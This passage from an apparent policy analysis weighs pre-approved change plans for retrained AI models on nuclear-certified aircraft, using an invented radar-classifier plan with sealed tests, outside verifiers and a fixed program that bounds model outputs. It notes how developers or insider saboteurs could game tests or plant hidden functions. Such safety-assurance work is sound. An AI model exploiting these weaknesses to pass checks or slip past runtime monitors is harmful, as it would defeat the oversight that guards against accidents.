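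The AI Act's exemption, like the FDA's, covers changes in how an AI system performs, but Article 43(4) does not set out a test procedure as detailed as the FDA's modification protocol.

### A sample plan for recognising radars

The plan below is invented, and its numbers are illustrative. It covers a model that runs on a nuclear-certified aircraft and identifies emitters. The model runs in a separate memory partition that sends nothing to nuclear critical software. The pilot's display shows the model's suggestion beside the existing system's identification.

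| Part of the plan | Rule |
| --- | --- |
| Permitted data | Recordings of known origin from the aircraft's existing type of receiver, with labels that two analysts have assigned independently |
| Fixed architecture | Same layers, input format and memory use, with 50 spare outputs for new radar types; no learning in flight |
| Accuracy limits | At least 90% correct on the new type. On older types, no more than 0.5 percentage points below either the latest or the original version |
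| Limit on new errors | No more than 0.5% of recordings of older types newly wrong |
| Limit on dangerous errors | No threat radar labelled harmless in 3,000 independent recordings |
| Independent check | A team outside the developer's company holds a sealed test set, runs the tests and reports only pass or fail, with two attempts per update |
| Previous version | Squadrons keep the last approved weights and restore them if a serious fault appears |
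| New application | Needed for a new architecture, receiver or purpose, for any data sent to other software, for a change to the plan, and after ten updates in any case |

A classifier usually has one output for each type it can recognise. Without the spare outputs, engineers would have to enlarge the network whenever they added a radar, and the architecture would not stay fixed.

The sealed test set contains 20,000 recordings of older radar types, including the 3,000 threat recordings. Suppose the latest version identifies 19,000 correctly, and a retrained version corrects 160 of the errors but misidentifies 60 recordings that the latest version got right. Accuracy rises from 95% to 95.5%, and the 60 new errors are only 0.3% of the recordings, so both results are within the limits. But if two of the new errors are cases where the model labels a missile battery's radar as harmless, the independent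 team still rejects the update.

Passing the 3,000 threat recordings would show, at 95% confidence, that the model labels fewer than about one threat radar in 1,000 as harmless. That assurance may be enough for a suggestion that the pilot can compare with another source, but it would be far too weak for software that could release a bomb.

The limit of two attempts per update keeps the developer from passing just by trying repeatedly. If an unsafe version had a 5% chance of passing each attempt by luck, it would have a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten independent attempts, but just under 10% in two. The team should also replace some of the sealed recordings regularly, because the developer can gradually learn what is in the set even from pass-or-fail results.

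Restoring the previous weights brings back exactly the model that passed earlier tests. It also removes the new radar type, so pilots need to know which version they have. The plan's limits do not cover radar modes that nobody has recorded.

The Air Force would also have to decide who enforces the accuracy limits, since nuclear safety regression tests do not cover them. The command that flies the aircraft would be a reasonable choice.

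### Could a plan cover nuclear critical software?

Supporters of such an extension could argue that delaying fixes is dangerous too. If engineers found that certified software sometimes lost a safing command, nuclear aircraft would keep the fault until the Air Force had certified a fix. With a plan in place, the fix might reach squadrons within weeks instead of many months.

But a plan has to describe changes specifically, so it cannot include the repair for a fault that has not been found. In the meantime, the Air Force also has the safer option of restricting the affected aircraft or taking them off nuclear duty. That would reduce the number of aircraft available for deterrence but would not increase the risk of an accidental detonation.

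A better argument for plans is that they set the pass marks before anyone knows the results, which makes it harder to accept a weak release just because it is late. The Air Force could get this benefit and keep independent examination by agreeing on the tests and pass marks in advance and still sending every release to the verifiers. This would probably also save time, because the certifying offices would not have to renegotiate the same requirements for each release.

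The first objection to extending the plans is the risk of sabotage. The FDA asks manufacturers about tampering, but it lets them run their own tests under a protocol they wrote, so a saboteur inside the company would know what a malicious change had to pass. The sample plan's sealed tests and outside team would address much of this objection. But the outside team would have to examine each release to search for hidden functions as thoroughly as a cross-check analysis does, and most of the time saved would be lost.

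Monitoring is another weakness. The FDA expects manufacturers to watch how devices perform after an update, and a heart-monitoring program may produce thousands of results a day. But crews almost never use the real commands for a nuclear weapon. They practise many of the steps with training equipment and inert bombs, and automatic records from those exercises could reveal unexpected signals, though the exercises are too few to reveal very rare faults.

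The most serious objection is that tests cannot show a retrained model is safe enough. Even if a model made no errors on 400,000 independent patients, the number in AliveCor's test data, the result would rule out only error rates above about one in 134,000 at 95% confidence. The Air Force's risk matrix includes far smaller probabilities.

The best reply is to have a small, fixed program check the model's output, so that safety does not depend on the model. For example, if a model produces corrections to the aircraft's position, the fixed program could reject any correction that would put the position more than 100 metres from the inertial system's estimate. If that program works, retraining the model cannot move the position beyond that limit. Verifiers could examine the fixed program once, and the developer could then retrain the model under a plan.

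The Air Force would have to change its rules on navigation software to allow this. The method also works only where a simple rule can separate safe outputs from unsafe ones. A correction wrong by 90 metres would still pass, so the verifiers would have to show that an error of that size was acceptable. The fixed program would remain nuclear critical software and would need a new certification whenever it changed.
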